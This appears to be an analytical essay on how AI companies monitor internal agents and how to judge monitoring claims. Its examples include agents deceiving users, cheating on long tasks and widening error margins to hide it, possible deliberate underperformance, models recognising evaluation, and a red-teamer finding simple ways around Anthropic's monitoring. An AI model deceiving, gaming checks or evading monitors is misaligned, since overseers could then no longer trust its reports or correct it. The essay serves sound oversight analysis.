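*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies separately examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people review and escalate the warnings.

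A high score on one of these measures can hide a low score on another. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions, spread evenly across all their activity. Monitors read 99.9% of that activity and flag 80% of the harmful actions they read, and staff act on half of the warnings. The monitors then read 999 of the harmful actions and flag about 799, and staff stop about 400, so about 600 get through despite almost perfect coverage.

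METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to BestHub's summary, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic escaped its automated monitors, and Anthropic's monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. The first figure measures coverage and the second measures accuracy, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

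OpenAI's 0.1% figure also has to be reconciled with the events of July, when hundreds of its agents attacked another company for days. The figure most likely referred to a narrower group, such as coding agents used by staff, and left out research tests. A coverage figure is of little use unless the company says which agents it counts.

Anthropic's figure depends on how well the artificial scenarios match real misconduct. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to BestHub's summary, some of the ways around the monitoring were simple. An average over standard scenarios wouldn't reveal a weakness that an agent could exploit every time.

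Monitoring can also miss some agents by accident. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Laboratories often use one of their own models as the monitor. OpenAI's "auto-review" uses a second model to decide whether to approve actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This result is encouraging for monitoring by a model from the same company, but the actions were blatant and OpenAI had already identified them as dangerous. According to BestHub's summary, stronger monitoring models caught strong agents more often in METR's tests. A laboratory's best monitor may therefore be a model closely related to the agent, and the laboratory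 has to weigh the monitor's strength against the errors the two models may share.

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which it says now covers the full record of all internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including the chain of thought. But the newsletter Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning is much less informative to monitors than that of earlier models. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to notice if the model secretly underperformed on purpose.

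### Agreeing with a conclusion and doubting the evidence

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Misalignment here means pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. In October 2026, METR published a review of that part of the report, and its best guess was that the rating was right.

METR reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

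METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion without trusting the method behind it, because a method can give the right answer when risk is low even if it doesn't work. But the main reason for agreeing with the conclusion gets weaker with every more capable model, and a method that can't detect a rising risk would keep producing the same answer.

The review also depended on private information, and outside reviewers can correct a company's account of itself only as far as the company gives them access. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy in its earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

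### Known cases are the ones that some check caught

The incidents that become known are mostly ones in which the agent's self-report failed and an outsider eventually found out. If an agent reports a problem accurately and someone fixes it, there is rarely a story to publish, and if it misreports and nobody notices, the case stays unknown. Counting these incidents would therefore give a misleading picture of how often self-reports fail and external checks succeed.

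Reviewers also catch some kinds of misconduct more often than others, so the cases they find don't represent misconduct as a whole. If agents file 100 crude false reports and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 50% of the crude ones and 2% of the subtle ones, then 50 of the 52 known cases will be crude.

| Kind of false report | Filed | Caught | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 50 | 50 |
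| Subtle | 100 | 2 | 98 |

Of the 52 known cases, 96% are crude, but two-thirds of the undetected reports are subtle. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that agents lie crudely, and might build a monitor that looks for crude lies.

About 25 of the 44 incidents in METR's early 2026 study involved deception, according to URIBurner's digest of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In 5 of them, the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. In one case, an agent cheated to get a result, then widened the margin of error to make the result look plausible. These figures cover only incidents that someone discovered, so they don't show how many went undetected.

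The same digest reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Because this rate is based on a defined set of runs, it is more informative than a list of incidents. It is a minimum because the investigators could count only the cheating they recognised.

Tests with known answers, such as Transluce's and OpenAI's tests with obstacles, avoid this problem, but agents may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, an evaluator quoted in Transformer, found that GPT-6 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was under evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

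Random audits of real work avoid that problem, as long as agents can't tell which sessions auditors will read. If auditors examine 300 random sessions and find nothing, the true rate of problems they can recognise is probably below 1%. At a company whose agents run a million sessions a month, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad sessions a month. There could also be any number of problems the auditors would fail to recognise.
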